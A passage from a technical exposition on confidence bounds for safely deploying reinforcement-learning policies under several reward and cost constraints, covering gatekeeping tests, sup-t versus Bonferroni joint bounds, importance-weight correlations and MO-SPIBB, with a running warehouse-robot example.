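The published proof gives every component test an error rate of α, as if all the metrics were bad at once. It doesn't cover the harder case, where a change harms one guardrail and helps everything else. The guarantee still holds in that case, because the company can release the change only if the test for the harmed guardrail gives a false pass.

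The α/S correction would affect the warehouse operator if it relaxed its demand on reward and accepted an improvement in either parcels per hour or average delivery time. It would then have to test each of these at 2.5%, with a critical value of 1.96, while the four cost tests stayed at 1.645. The margin of 1.9 for parcels per hour would no longer be enough, so the candidate would pass only if its margin on delivery time exceeded 1.96. Because adding a second way to succeed makes each reward test stricter, the operator should add one only if it has a fair chance of succeeding.

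Spotify's full rule also requires that no metric is significantly worse and that no quality check fails, such as a check that the two groups have the planned relative sizes. These two conditions can only stop a release, so they can't increase the chance of a wrong one, and the guardrails are still tested at α. But the added conditions can stop a good change by mistake, so Schultzberg and colleagues limit this risk by dividing a separate error allowance among them.

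A cost limit in an offline problem needs a guardrail test, which blocks a change until the data show that its cost is acceptable. A test for significant deterioration is not enough, because it blocks a change only if the data show harm, and with very little data almost any change passes.

### What the approval guarantee leaves out

Testing at the full δ doesn't provide simultaneous bounds. If the five estimates are independent, the five lower bounds at 1.645 all hold only 77% of the time. The operator can announce that the candidate meets every claim, but can't publish the five bounds with joint 95% confidence or tighten the limits afterwards to match them.

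The operator can still report one joint figure if all the margins are on a common scale fixed in advance, such as a percentage of the baseline or the limit. Let claim j be the one with the smallest true margin, Δⱼ. The smallest of the five lower bounds can't be larger than Lⱼ, and Lⱼ is at most Δⱼ with probability at least 95%. So with 95% confidence, every true margin is at least as large as the smallest lower bound. For example, if the baseline moves 50 parcels an hour, the bound of 0.51 parcels is about 1%. If the four cost bounds are larger than that, the operator can state that the candidate meets all five claims by at least 1%.

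#### Approved and bad, or bad among the approved

The guarantee limits the probability that a candidate is both bad and approved, but δ doesn't limit the share of policies already in service that are bad.

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 candidate policies, each on fresh test data. Of these, 900 fall just short on one claim and meet the others easily, so each has nearly a 5% chance of approval. The other 100 are good and pass half the time. The operator approves about 45 bad policies and 50 good ones, so about 47% of the approved policies are bad even though only 4.5% of the checks end in a wrong approval.

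Improving the candidates does the most to lower the share of approved policies that are bad. If half of the 1,000 candidates had been good, the operator would have approved about 25 bad policies and 250 good ones, so 9% of the approved policies would have been bad. A stricter δ helps less because it also blocks good policies. With the original 900 bad candidates and one difficult claim for each good candidate, an operator using δ = 1% approves about nine bad policies and 25 good ones, so 26% of the approved policies are still bad.

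#### The price of individual bounds

*Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (Hothorn, 2021) helps show how much an operator gives up by insisting on individual bounds as well as a decision. It compares two ways of requiring success on every endpoint. One is the intersection–union test, which tests each component at 5%. The other first adjusts all the p-values together, accounting for the correlation between endpoints, and then requires every adjusted p-value to be below 5%. The second method gives simultaneous confidence intervals and a separate verdict on each endpoint.

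The simulations used groups of 20 subjects. The figures below cover cases where each endpoint, tested alone at 5%, would succeed about 70% to 80% of the time.

| Endpoints | Correlation | All succeed, each at 5% | All succeed, adjusted together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 65% | 60% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 61% | 53% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 64% | 56% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 54% | 39% | 0.73 |
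| 3 | 0.09 | 41% | 19% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 35% | 19% | 0.54 |

Hothorn concludes that the loss is smaller when the endpoints are more strongly correlated, and the simulations clearly support this. He also concludes that the loss shrinks as the number of endpoints grows, but this is hard to see in the results, where the ratio is lower for three and four endpoints than for two at both correlations. In his worked example, on a drug that lowers blood lipids, he writes that both methods reject the hypothesis that some effect is missing, but neither does, because the largest p-values are 0.68 and 0.34.

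Using individual bounds reduces the number of successful trials only slightly when the estimates are strongly correlated, but can halve it when they are nearly independent. An operator could avoid this reduction by deciding with full-δ tests and then publishing wider simultaneous bounds for information. This would look odd in the warehouse, where the operator would approve the candidate because its reward passes at the critical value of 1.645, and then publish an equal-split lower bound of −0.85 parcels an hour, which doesn't exclude a loss. Each statement is valid at 95% on its own, but readers are likely to ask which one the operator believes.

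### Whether reward needs a certificate

The reward is the weakest claim in the warehouse, and one response is not to certify it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses human judgements of the model's answers to train a reward model, which scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model, which scores how harmful it is. On one part of the prompts, the method searches for the most helpful language model whose estimated cost, plus an allowance for uncertainty, stays within a limit. The allowance makes this candidate more likely to pass the safety test that follows. The test is the usual Seldonian check on held-out data, using an upper confidence bound on the average cost from Student's t at the full δ. If the candidate fails, the user may go back to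 the base model.

The theorem guarantees that the returned model stays within the cost limit with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the average cost is normally distributed. Because this is the only claim, δ does not need to be divided. The theorem does not limit the chance that the new model is less helpful than the old one. Chittepu and colleagues instead measured helpfulness, using GPT-4 as the judge on 100 new prompts. One of their models won 55% of comparisons with a model from Safe RLHF, an earlier method without guarantees, and lost 30%.

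To check the guarantee, they ran 30 trials at δ = 0.1 with a small language model and found no unsafe results. If the true failure rate had been 10% and the trials independent, the chance of this would have been about 4%, so the result is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 10%. But every candidate model in those trials was safe and passed the safety test. Because the test never had to reject an unsafe model, the trials are better evidence that the careful training works than that the test does. The guarantee also concerns the cost model's scores, which may differ from real harm.

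The case for leaving reward out is strongest when a loss of reward does little harm and is easy to reverse. A warehouse manager will soon notice if the robots carry fewer parcels and can bring back the old policy, but an injury can't be reversed. Under the full-δ rule, dropping the reward claim removes one way for a good policy to fail. It doesn't make the cost tests easier, because they were already at 5%. With true margins of 2.5 for the reward and 4.5 for the costs, dropping the reward claim raises the pass rate from 80% to 99%.

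Yet costs alone are a poor basis for deployment, because a robot that never moves has no collisions, damages nothing and uses hardly any energy. Most users will therefore want some condition on reward. They could require only that the estimated gain be positive. This proves little about the reward, but it does not weaken the cost guarantee, since an extra condition can only make approval rarer. They could also treat reward as a guardrail. If the operator can accept a loss of one parcel an hour, the claim becomes "the candidate moves at most one parcel an hour fewer than the baseline". Its standardised margin is (3.8 + 1) / 2.0 = 2.4, up from 1.9.

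### Costs first, then reward

An operator may want to deploy on the strength of the costs and still announce a gain in reward if the data support one. There are then two statements that could be false, "all costs are within their limits" and "reward improves". If the operator fixes the order of the tests in advance, it can use the full δ for both:

1. Test every cost at level δ. If any test fails, keep the baseline and announce nothing.
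2. If all the cost tests pass, deploy the candidate and test the reward at level δ. If that test passes too, announce the improvement.

The probability of at least one false announcement is at most δ, not 2δ, whichever claims the candidate fails to meet. If the candidate breaks the limit on cost j, the operator announces something only if the test for cost j errs, which has probability at most δ. A false announcement about reward can then occur only on the same data, so it doesn't increase this probability. If the candidate keeps every cost limit but doesn't improve the reward, the statement about costs is true and only the reward test can err, again with probability at most δ. If the candidate meets every claim, the operator has nothing false to announce.

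The FDA's guidance calls the same procedure serial gatekeeping. If all the co-primary endpoints succeed at level α, the company may test a second family of endpoints at the full α, correcting within that family if it contains more than one endpoint. The simplest version is the fixed-sequence method, which tests one endpoint after another at the full α and stops at the first failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues use it to test a list of candidate settings, and they show that its error rate equals the probability that the first false hypothesis on the list passes.

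An operator can also test the costs in sequence, starting with near-collisions. It approves the same candidates as before, because approval still requires every test to pass at δ, but it can report more when it refuses one. If near-collisions and damaged parcels pass and energy use fails, the operator may still report that the candidate keeps the first two limits, so the engineers know to look at energy use.

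This method suits nested claims about the same quantity well. The operator can first test whether the candidate loses at most one parcel an hour, and then whether it gains anything. The margins are 2.4 and 1.9, so both claims pass the 1.645 threshold. The FDA allows the same step from "not much worse" to "better" for a single endpoint without correction.

A failure early in the sequence blocks every later claim. In the guidance's example, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59, so the company can claim nothing about the second, even though its p-value is 0.001. If the warehouse operator tested reward first and the reward margin were 1.2, it could certify none of the four costs, although their margins are all at least 2.6. If it tested the costs first, it would deploy the candidate and make no announcement about reward.

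The operator has to fix the order before it sees the test results. If it sorts the claims afterwards, from largest margin to smallest, it will announce every claim whose margin exceeds 1.645, regardless of the others. For a candidate that falls just short on five independent claims, the error rate is then 23%, the same as when the shares are chosen after the results.

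## Joint confidence bounds that use the correlation between estimates

An operator that wants to publish a lower bound for every claim needs a critical value above 1.645, but the Bonferroni value of 2.326 is larger than necessary when the errors tend to occur together. The operator can estimate the correlation between the errors from the test data and choose a critical value between the two.

### How coinciding errors waste the budget

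The Bonferroni split limits the average number of wrong bounds, E[N], to 5%. The operator wants to limit the probability that at least one bound is wrong, and the two are related by

Pr(N ≥ 1) = E[N] / E[N | N ≥ 1].

The probability that at least one bound is wrong equals the sum of the individual failure probabilities divided by the average number of wrong bounds on data sets where at least one is wrong. If no two bounds are ever wrong on the same data set, this average is 1 and the operator uses the full 5% failure budget. If the five estimates are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the average is about 2.3. The probability that at least one of the five Bonferroni bounds is wrong is then 2.2%, so more than half of the budget goes unused.

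An operator that knew about this correlation could let each of the five bounds err 2.4% of the time instead of 1%. The error rates would add up to 12%, but the errors would overlap so much that the chance of at least one would still be 5%.

Published descriptions of the Bonferroni split disagree about what it assumes. *Wild inference for wild SVARs with application to volatility-based IV* (2024) describes it as assuming the worst possible dependence between estimates, which is more accurate than the statement in *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons* (Zivich, Cole and colleagues, 2025) that it assumes independence. The two cases differ little, though, because the probability that at least one bound fails is 4.9% under independence and 5% in the worst case.

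### The sup-t algorithm

All k lower bounds are correct if and only if the largest standardised error, maxᵢ (Δ̂ᵢ − Δᵢ)/sᵢ, is at most the critical value. The smallest valid critical value is therefore the one that this maximum exceeds with probability δ. Statisticians call these sup-t bounds, after the supremum, or largest value, of several t-statistics.

The distribution of the maximum depends on the correlations and generally has no simple formula, but a computer can simulate it. Cho and colleagues do this in SNPL, in a setting with one decision per user. The procedure below is adapted to one candidate policy and the k claims used here.

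1. For each test trajectory j and each claim i, compute the trajectory's contribution dᵢⱼ to the estimated margin, so that Δ̂ᵢ is the average of dᵢⱼ over the n trajectories.
2. Estimate the k × k covariance matrix Σ̂ of these contributions. The entry for claims a and b is (1/n) Σⱼ (dₐⱼ − Δ̂ₐ)(d_bⱼ − Δ̂_b), and the standard error of claim i is sᵢ = √(Σ̂ᵢᵢ/n).
3. Draw a random vector from the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ̂. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation √Σ̂ᵢᵢ, and record the largest result.
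4. Repeat step 3 many times. Let q be the value that only a share δ of the recorded maxima exceed.
5. Report Lᵢ = Δ̂ᵢ − q·sᵢ for every claim.

Cho and colleagues record the smallest coordinate and take its lower quantile, which is −q because the normal distribution is symmetric. The formula for the bound printed in their paper subtracts this negative number and multiplies it by a variance, but it should add the number and multiply it by a standard deviation.

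Zivich and colleagues suggest about 10,000 draws in step 4. With five claims, that leaves a simulation error of roughly 0.02 in q, and 100,000 draws reduce it to about 0.006. The larger simulation takes little compute because each draw involves only k numbers.

Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller (2017), in *Simultaneous Confidence Bands*, compare the common ways of building joint confidence bounds. Most have the form "estimate plus or minus a constant times the standard error", and sup-t uses the smallest constant that gives the required joint coverage. Using the same constant for every claim gives them all the same error rate. An operator with stricter requirements for one claim can instead fix the ratios between the claims' constants in advance, then use simulation to find how far to scale them all to reach the required joint coverage.

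For five claims with equal correlations and δ = 0.05, the one-sided critical values are:

| Method and correlation | Critical value | Lower bound on the reward gain (parcels an hour) | Trajectories needed, relative to Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, any dependence | 2.33 | −0.85 | 100% |
| Sup-t, correlation 0 | 2.32 | −0.84 | 99% |
| Sup-t, correlation 0.5 | 2.23 | −0.66 | 92% |
| Sup-t, correlation 0.9 | 1.97 | −0.14 | 72% |
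| Sup-t, correlation 1 | 1.645 | +0.51 | 50% |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, so the number needed for a bound of a given width grows with the square of the critical value. The last column uses this relationship. A moderate correlation reduces the data needed by about 8%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by about 28%.

Even with a common correlation of 0.9, the warehouse operator can't certify the gain in parcels, because the reward margin of 1.9 is below the required 1.97. The correlation would have to be above about 0.94. The operator can still approve the candidate with the full-δ tests. Cho and colleagues approve a policy only if all its joint bounds are positive. This is stricter than the approval guarantee requires for one policy fixed in advance, but their bounds also have to cover several candidates at once.

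The method's gain varies widely in other fields. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller estimated how output responds month by month to a change in monetary policy. Estimates for neighbouring months are strongly correlated, and the sup-t bounds were about 35% narrower than Bonferroni bounds. Zivich and colleagues used a trial of HIV drugs with 1,571 participants to estimate the effect of treatment on two kinds of immune cell. The estimates had a correlation of only about 0.23, and the two-sided critical value fell from 2.24 to 2.23. When they reported four coefficients from one regression, the sup-t intervals were about 8% narrower. For policies learned from logs, the gain therefore depends on the strength and sign of the correlation between the off-policy estimates.

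### Why a confidence ellipsoid is wider

A confidence ellipsoid also uses the full covariance matrix, and it might look like the more natural choice. With V = Σ̂/n, it contains every vector of true margins Δ that satisfies

(Δ̂ − Δ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (Δ̂ − Δ) ≤ χ²,

where χ² is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, which is 11.07 for k = 5. When two estimates are strongly correlated, the region is long and thin, and it excludes combinations of errors that the data make implausible.

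To bound a single claim, the operator has to find the lowest and highest values of Δᵢ in the ellipsoid. These are Δ̂ᵢ ± √11.07·sᵢ, or 3.33 standard errors on each side. The corresponding two-sided Bonferroni value is 2.58. The correlations don't affect the ellipsoid's bounds, because they tilt and flatten it without changing how far it extends along each axis. In the warehouse, where the largest margin is 3.0, no claim would pass. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller's supplementary appendix (2018) cites a proof from 1977 that the Bonferroni value is always smaller for two or more claims when the error rate is below 50%.

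The ellipsoid is smaller than the sup-t box overall but wider along the axes. With five independent estimates, its volume is about 60% of the box's. *(Visualizing) Plausible Treatment Effect Paths* (2025) compares the two regions in this way. The ellipsoid is smaller because it excludes the box's corners, where several estimates are wrong by a large amount at once. To keep its coverage, it must extend further along the axes, and separate claims about each estimate depend only on the region's width along those axes.

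In return, the ellipsoid covers every weighted sum of the five margins at once. Suppose the estimates are independent with the same standard error s, and a manager decides after seeing the data to examine the sum of all five margins. The ellipsoid gives that sum an interval of ±7.4s, while adding the half-widths of the sup-t box gives ±12.8s. An operator that expects to choose trade-offs between reward and costs after seeing the data may want an ellipsoid, but one with a fixed list of limits doesn't need the extra coverage.

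Results from other settings support this. *Fixed-smoothing Uniform Inference for Quantile Regression* (2026) reports that bounds derived from an ellipsoid tend to be too conservative. In simulations, Miyazato Szini (2026), in *A Pairwise Differencing Distribution Regression Approach for Network Models*, found that sup-t bounds had the right joint coverage, while the ellipsoid-based test had the wrong error rate for some coefficients as the number of estimates grew. That test also produces only one pass-or-fail result, so an operator whose candidate failed would not learn which limit caused the failure.

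### How shared importance weights correlate the estimates

Off-policy estimates of reward and costs have a source of correlation that most other applications lack, because all outcomes of a trajectory share the same importance weight. If heavily weighted trips happen to be over-represented in the test data, so that the average weight is 1.2 instead of the expected 1, the estimates for parcels, collisions and energy all tend to be about 20% too high.

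The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. Let W be the weight of a trajectory and Rₐ and R_b two of its totals, with averages μₐ and μ_b. The expected weight is E[W] = 1. If the totals are independent of the weight, the covariance of the two weighted values is

Cov(WRₐ, WR_b) = E[W²]·Cov(Rₐ, R_b) + (E[W²] − 1)·μₐμ_b.

The first term comes from outcomes that occur together, such as near-collisions and damaged parcels on the same trip. The second comes from the weights alone. It is positive whenever both averages are positive and grows as the weights become more variable.

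If the totals are independent of each other and of the weight, the first term is zero. If they are also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and E[W²] = 5, the covariance is (5 − 1) × ½ × ½ = 1. Each weighted value has variance E[W²]·E[R²] − μ² = 5/3 − 1/4 ≈ 1.42, so the correlation between two estimates is 1/1.42 ≈ 0.71, even though the totals are independent.

#### Reward and cost errors have opposite signs

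A lower confidence bound on a margin is wrong only if the estimated margin is too high, which for a cost means that the estimated cost is too low. Shared weights make all the cost estimates too low on the same data sets, so the harmful errors of two costs have a correlation of +0.71.

For the reward, the harmful error is an estimate that is too high. Data sets that overstate the reward also overstate the costs, which makes the cost margins look worse than they are. The harmful errors of reward and cost therefore have a correlation of −0.71. If the reward claim is a comparison with the baseline's return on the same trajectories, each trajectory contributes (W − 1)R instead of WR, and the correlation is −0.73.

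With one reward and one cost, the operator then gains nothing from sup-t, because the two errors almost never coincide and the critical value is 1.96, the same as under the Bonferroni split. With one reward and four costs, the critical value is about 2.22. It would be 2.14 if all five harmful errors were positively correlated at 0.71, so the opposite sign of the reward removes almost half of the possible reduction from the Bonferroni value.

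Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller's appendix shows that independence is the worst case for two-sided sup-t intervals, where a negative correlation helps as much as a positive one. But for one-sided bounds, negatively correlated errors are slightly worse than independent ones. An operator who runs standard two-sided software on a deployment problem would get a needlessly large critical value and would miss the effect of the correlation's sign.

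### Removing the correlation instead of using it

The second term in the covariance formula is noise. It arises because the average weight in the test data differs from 1, and the operator can observe that average. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n corrects for it. In large samples, the resulting self-normalised estimate behaves like an average of W(Rᵢ − Jᵢ), where Jᵢ is the candidate's true average for quantity i. When the totals are independent of the weight, the covariance becomes

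Cov = E[W²]·Cov(Rₐ, R_b),

and the term caused by the shared weights is gone. In the example, the correlation falls from 0.71 to zero, and the variance of each estimate falls from 1.42 to 5/12, or 0.42.

The critical value goes back up to 2.32, but the standard error shrinks by 46%, so the bounds are much narrower:

| Estimate and critical value | Width below the estimate, times √n |
|---|---|
| Plain weights, Bonferroni | 2.77 |
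| Plain weights, sup-t | 2.64 |
| Self-normalised weights, Bonferroni | 1.50 |
| Self-normalised weights, sup-t | 1.50 |

Using the correlation makes the bounds 5% narrower, while removing its cause through self-normalisation makes them 46% narrower. The example favours self-normalisation because its outcomes are independent of the weights, which is seldom true in practice. The self-normalised estimate is also biased in small samples. Still, a strong correlation between estimates of largely unrelated outcomes suggests that the estimator is using the data inefficiently.

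The way an outcome is scored can create the same problem. Scoring a trip as 1 if it has no collision, the workaround described earlier for long upper tails, makes the plain estimate much noisier when collisions are rare. Suppose 1% of trips have a collision, independently of the weight, and E[W²] = 5 again. The variance is about 0.05 when collisions are scored as 1 and about 3.97 when collision-free trips are scored as 1, so the second method has a standard error about nine times as large for the same claim. It would also make the harmful errors of reward and cost positively correlated, which would reduce the sup-t critical value, but not by enough to offset the extra noise. With self-normalised weights, both ways of scoring give the same estimate of the margin.

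The doubly robust estimate that Cho and colleagues use goes further by starting from a model's prediction of each outcome and using the weight only to correct the prediction error. In the example, a model that always predicted the average of ½ would reduce the weighted part of the variance to 0.42, and a better model would reduce it more. Their sup-t step therefore uses the correlations that remain after the estimate has removed much of the shared noise.

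When the logs come from several old policies, the denominator of the weight also affects the variance. *Adaptive Budgeted Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (2026) compares dividing by the action's probability under the old policy that took it with dividing by its average probability over all the old policies, weighted by how much data each supplied. Using the average never gives a larger variance, and it avoids infinite variance when one old policy never took an action that the candidate takes but another did. For joint statements about several policies, the paper offers the same choice between a Bonferroni value and a simulated maximum.

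### Asymptotic against finite-sample validity

The main objection to sup-t bounds is that they are only asymptotically valid. The proof lets the number of observations go to infinity, so that the estimates become jointly normal and the estimated covariance matrix approaches the true one. With moderate weights, a finite sample can be large enough for this to hold approximately. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) simulated experiments in which a treatment is switched on and off over 2,000 periods. Separate 95% intervals covered a whole curve of effects only 62% to 69% of the time, while sup-t bounds covered it 94% to 95% of the time. But the separate intervals in those simulations were already individually accurate, and a sup-t critical value can't correct intervals that aren't.

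Importance weights over many steps can easily make these bounds wrong. Suppose that at each of ten junctions, the warehouse candidate turns left with probability 0.8 and the baseline turned left with probability 0.5, and both otherwise turn right. Each step multiplies the weight W by 1.6 or 0.4, so E[W²] is 1.36¹⁰, or about 22. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of trajectories by E[W²]. For 2,500 trips, this gives about 115 with ten junctions and about five with twenty.

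The weighted costs also have a long tail, with a skewness of about 20 over ten junctions if costs are again uniform and independent of the weight. The correction used earlier for the t bound then implies that a cost bound with a nominal error rate of 1% fails about 3% of the time. The correction is rough at such a high skewness, but the error rate is clearly above the nominal 1%, which is the dangerous direction for a cost bound.

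#### When one trajectory determines the correlations

Sup-t bounds have another weakness that Bonferroni bounds don't share. If one trip has by far the largest weight, it dominates the covariance matrix as well as the estimates. With plain weights, the estimated correlations between costs then approach 1 whatever the true correlations are, which lowers the simulated critical value. The operator would therefore use the smallest critical value on the data sets where the estimates are least reliable.

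Self-normalised weights cause a different problem. The dominant trip pulls every average towards its own outcomes, so its deviation from the average looks small and the standard errors are too low. This affects both Bonferroni and sup-t bounds.

The Bonferroni split needs only the k variances. *Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations* (Hassler, Pohle and Zahn, 2026) points out that this protects it from errors in the many covariances. The switchback paper treats Bonferroni as the fallback when the joint covariance is unstable. But a Bonferroni bound based on Student's t still relies on each estimate being roughly normal.

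Dependence between trajectories causes a similar problem. The warehouse's trips on a busy day may all be slow, and a formula that treats them as independent will underestimate the standard errors. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) studies this problem for forecasts evaluated over time. It estimates the standard errors and the sup-t critical value by resampling blocks of consecutive observations, keeping all the outcomes of each period together. In simulations without dependence over time, both sup-t and Bonferroni bounds had close to the intended 90% coverage. With strong dependence, sup-t bounds had coverage below 90%, particularly with many estimates and few periods. The paper recommends Bonferroni bounds for such data because their extra width offsets part of the error. A warehouse operator could resample whole days in the same way, which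 would also keep each trip's weight attached to all its outcomes.

#### Why users accept the approximation

The reply to the objection is that bounds valid at every sample size are often too wide to approve anything. Cho and colleagues also give a finite-sample version of their method, which combines an empirical Bernstein inequality with the union bound. For a single policy and k claims, it subtracts from each estimated margin

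σ̂ᵢ·√(2 ln(3k/(2δ)) / n) + 3R·ln(3k/(2δ)) / n,

where σ̂ᵢ is the standard deviation of the contributions to claim i and R is the width of the range in which they can lie.

With five claims and δ = 0.05, the first term is 3.17 standard errors, nearly as much as in the Bernstein bound that Satija and colleagues found too conservative. The second term is small in their text-message study, where each user received one decision and each option had a probability of one half. But over ten junctions, the weight can be as large as 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. If the cost lies between 0 and 1, the range is also 110, and with 2,500 trips the second term is 0.66. Except by luck, the operator could then certify a cost limit only if the true cost were below it by at least about two thirds of the cost scale.

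Cho and colleagues argue on these grounds that the asymptotic version is more useful in large samples, but their results also show its risk in small ones. One comparison had at most 500 observations, three quarters of which were used to choose the policy. As many as 44% of the approved policies broke a limit, at an error budget of 10%. A share above 10% doesn't by itself prove that the approval guarantee failed. Cho and colleagues attribute the high share to a failure of the normal approximation, which is plausible because at most 125 observations were left for the check.

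For short decision sequences with moderate weights and thousands of independent records, the asymptotic bounds are reasonable. For long sequences with highly variable weights, neither version gives the operator a usable certificate, because the asymptotic bound may be false and the finite-sample bound may be too wide. To tell these cases apart before choosing a bound, the operator can compute the effective sample size and the share of the total weight in the few heaviest trajectories, preferably on the training set. If the covariances are in doubt but the separate estimates look sound, the operator can use the Bonferroni value, which is only 4% larger than the sup-t value at a correlation of 0.5.

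## One confidence set for the environment that serves every objective

Sup-t bounds start with a separate estimate for each claim and then account for the errors these estimates share. With a model-based method, the operator first estimates how the warehouse responds to each action, builds one confidence set around that estimate, and computes bounds on the reward and every cost from the environments in the set. If the true environment is in the set, all of these bounds are correct, however many there are.

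### How every claim inherits the same bound

The method needs a finite set of states and actions, such as 100 floor positions and four directions of travel. For each state x and action a, the transition probabilities p(· | x, a) give the chance of each possible next state. The operator doesn't know these probabilities but can estimate them with p̂(· | x, a), the fraction of logged visits to (x, a) that led to each next state. The confidence set Ξ contains every environment whose transition probabilities are close enough to p̂ for every state-action pair.

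Suppose the operator can calculate each cost from the state and the action. Energy use might depend only on the direction and the load, and a near-collision might be any state in which a person is too close. The transition probabilities are then the only unknown, and for any policy π they determine the average reward and every average cost. The operator takes the worst case in the set as the lower bound on each margin:

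Lᵢ(π) = min Δᵢ(π, m) over all environments m in Ξ.

If the true environment is in Ξ, no bound Lᵢ(π) can exceed the corresponding true margin. A bound can therefore be wrong only if the true environment lies outside the set, and the operator builds the set so that this happens with probability at most δ. Adding another cost requires no further δ, even if a manager thinks of it after seeing the results. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) uses the same argument for a single objective. If the set contains the true environment, a policy's true gain over the baseline is at least its smallest gain in the set.

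The bounds also hold for every policy at once, so the operator can search for a policy and certify it on the same data. But the method assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, an assumption importance sampling doesn't need. If battery charge affects how a robot moves and the state leaves it out, the confidence set may exclude the real warehouse no matter how much data the operator collects.

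### The error terms in MO-SPIBB

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced SPIBB, a single-objective method that copies the baseline policy wherever the data are scarce. Satija and colleagues extended it to d objectives as MO-SPIBB. They don't assume that the rewards and costs are known, so their set Ξ limits two kinds of error for every state and action:

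‖p(· | x, a) − p̂(· | x, a)‖₁ ≤ e(x, a), and |rᵢ(x, a) − r̂ᵢ(x, a)| ≤ e(x, a) · r_max for every objective i.

The first expression adds up the absolute errors over all next states, which gives a number between 0 and 2. In the second, rᵢ is the average reward on objective i, with costs counted as negative rewards, and r_max is the largest possible size of a reward. After n visits to a pair, the error terms are

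e_p = √((2/n) · ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ′)) for the transitions, and

e_r = √((2/n) · ln(2|X||A|d / δ″)) for the rewards,

where |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ = δ′ + δ″.

Both formulas come from the union bound. The factor |X||A| covers all the state-action pairs, and d covers the objectives. The factor 2^|X| appears because the total transition error is twice the largest error in the probability of landing in any group of states, and |X| states form 2^|X| groups. The method therefore divides its failure probability mostly among groups of states rather than among claims.

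Satija and colleagues set the two errors equal so that a single e describes both. This requires 2^|X|/δ′ = d/δ″, or

δ″ = dδ′2^(−|X|).

With 100 states, ten objectives and δ′ = 0.1, the rewards get a share of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The total is δ = δ′(1 + d2^(−|X|)), which is practically δ′. Satija and colleagues conclude that e grows with the square root of the logarithm of d, "almost imperceptibly". The growth is even slower than that. Substituting for δ′ gives

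e = √((2/n) · ln(2|X||A|(2^|X| + d) / δ)),

so the number of objectives is merely added to 2^|X|.

### Extra objectives are cheap because the first is expensive

The table gives the errors for 100 states, four actions and 100 visits to each state-action pair, with an error budget of 0.1 for each row. Both kinds of error can be at most 2 on these scales.

| What the bound covers | Error after 100 visits per pair | Visits per pair for an error of 0.1 |
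|---|---|---|
| Transitions, any next state possible | 1.25 | 15,700 |
| Transitions, two possible next states, known in advance | 0.46 | 2,100 |
| Rewards, 1 objective | 0.42 | 1,800 |
| Rewards, 10 objectives | 0.48 | 2,300 |
| Rewards, 100 objectives | 0.52 | 2,700 |

A transition error of 1.25 is so large that even if a robot reached the next junction on all 100 logged attempts, the set would still include environments where it ends up somewhere else 62% of the time. The rewards of ten objectives are much easier to bound than the transitions, and going from one objective to ten adds only 0.06 to the reward error.

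Setting the two errors equal is also an odd way to divide δ, because it raises the reward error to match the transition error of 1.25. If the operator gave the rewards half of a total budget of 0.1, the reward error for ten objectives would fall to 0.49, while the transition error would rise only to 1.26. Over a long horizon this makes little difference to the final bound, because a wrong transition can affect every later step while a wrong reward affects only one.

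Transition errors accumulate over time. With a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, a standard inequality limits the resulting error in a policy's value to γe/(1 − γ) times v_max, the largest size a value can have. At γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. Two values can't differ by more than 2v_max anyway, so the inequality is informative only when e is below about 0.02. With 100 states, that takes about 380,000 visits to every state-action pair.

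Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found a similar requirement for single-objective SPIBB. In their test problem, which has 25 states and five actions, a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the new policy scores no more than 8 below the baseline, which scores about 30, SPIBB needs 1,832,114 visits to a state-action pair before it may change the policy there. Adding nine more objectives would raise this number by less than one visit.

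Much of this data is needed because any state is allowed to follow any other. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen et al., 2023) treats a move with many possible outcomes as a chain of yes-or-no steps. At each step, the robot either reaches the next state on a list or continues down the chain. The chain is used only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. The number of visits needed per pair then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. For 100 states and four actions, the logarithm in the formula falls from about 78 to about 16, which cuts the data needed to about a fifth. Ten objectives would still add less than 1% to the number inside the logarithm.

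### How MO-SPIBB limits departures from the baseline

Satija and colleagues' MO-SPIBB maximises the user's weighted sum of returns in the estimated environment, subject to two constraints in every state. It doesn't search for the policy with the best worst-case performance in Ξ, because that problem is NP-hard and Laroche and colleagues had found the worst-case approach too conservative in experiments.

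The first comes from Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, whose method is known as Soft-SPIBB. It limits how far the new policy π may depart from the baseline π₀:

Σₐ e(x, a) · |π(a | x) − π₀(a | x)| ≤ ε.

The user chooses ε, and changing the probability of a more uncertain action uses up more of it. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the warehouse logs contain 100 visits to each pair, so that e = 1.25. Moving a probability q from one action to another changes two probabilities by q each, so 2 × 1.25 × q must be at most 0.1. The policy can therefore shift by at most four percentage points. With 10,000 visits per pair, e falls to 0.125 and the policy can shift by up to 40 points.

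The second constraint concerns advantages. The advantage of an action on objective i is the extra return from taking that action once and then following the baseline, compared with following the baseline throughout. For each objective, the average advantage under the new policy must not be negative:

Σₐ π(a | x) · Advᵢ(x, a) ≥ 0 for every i.

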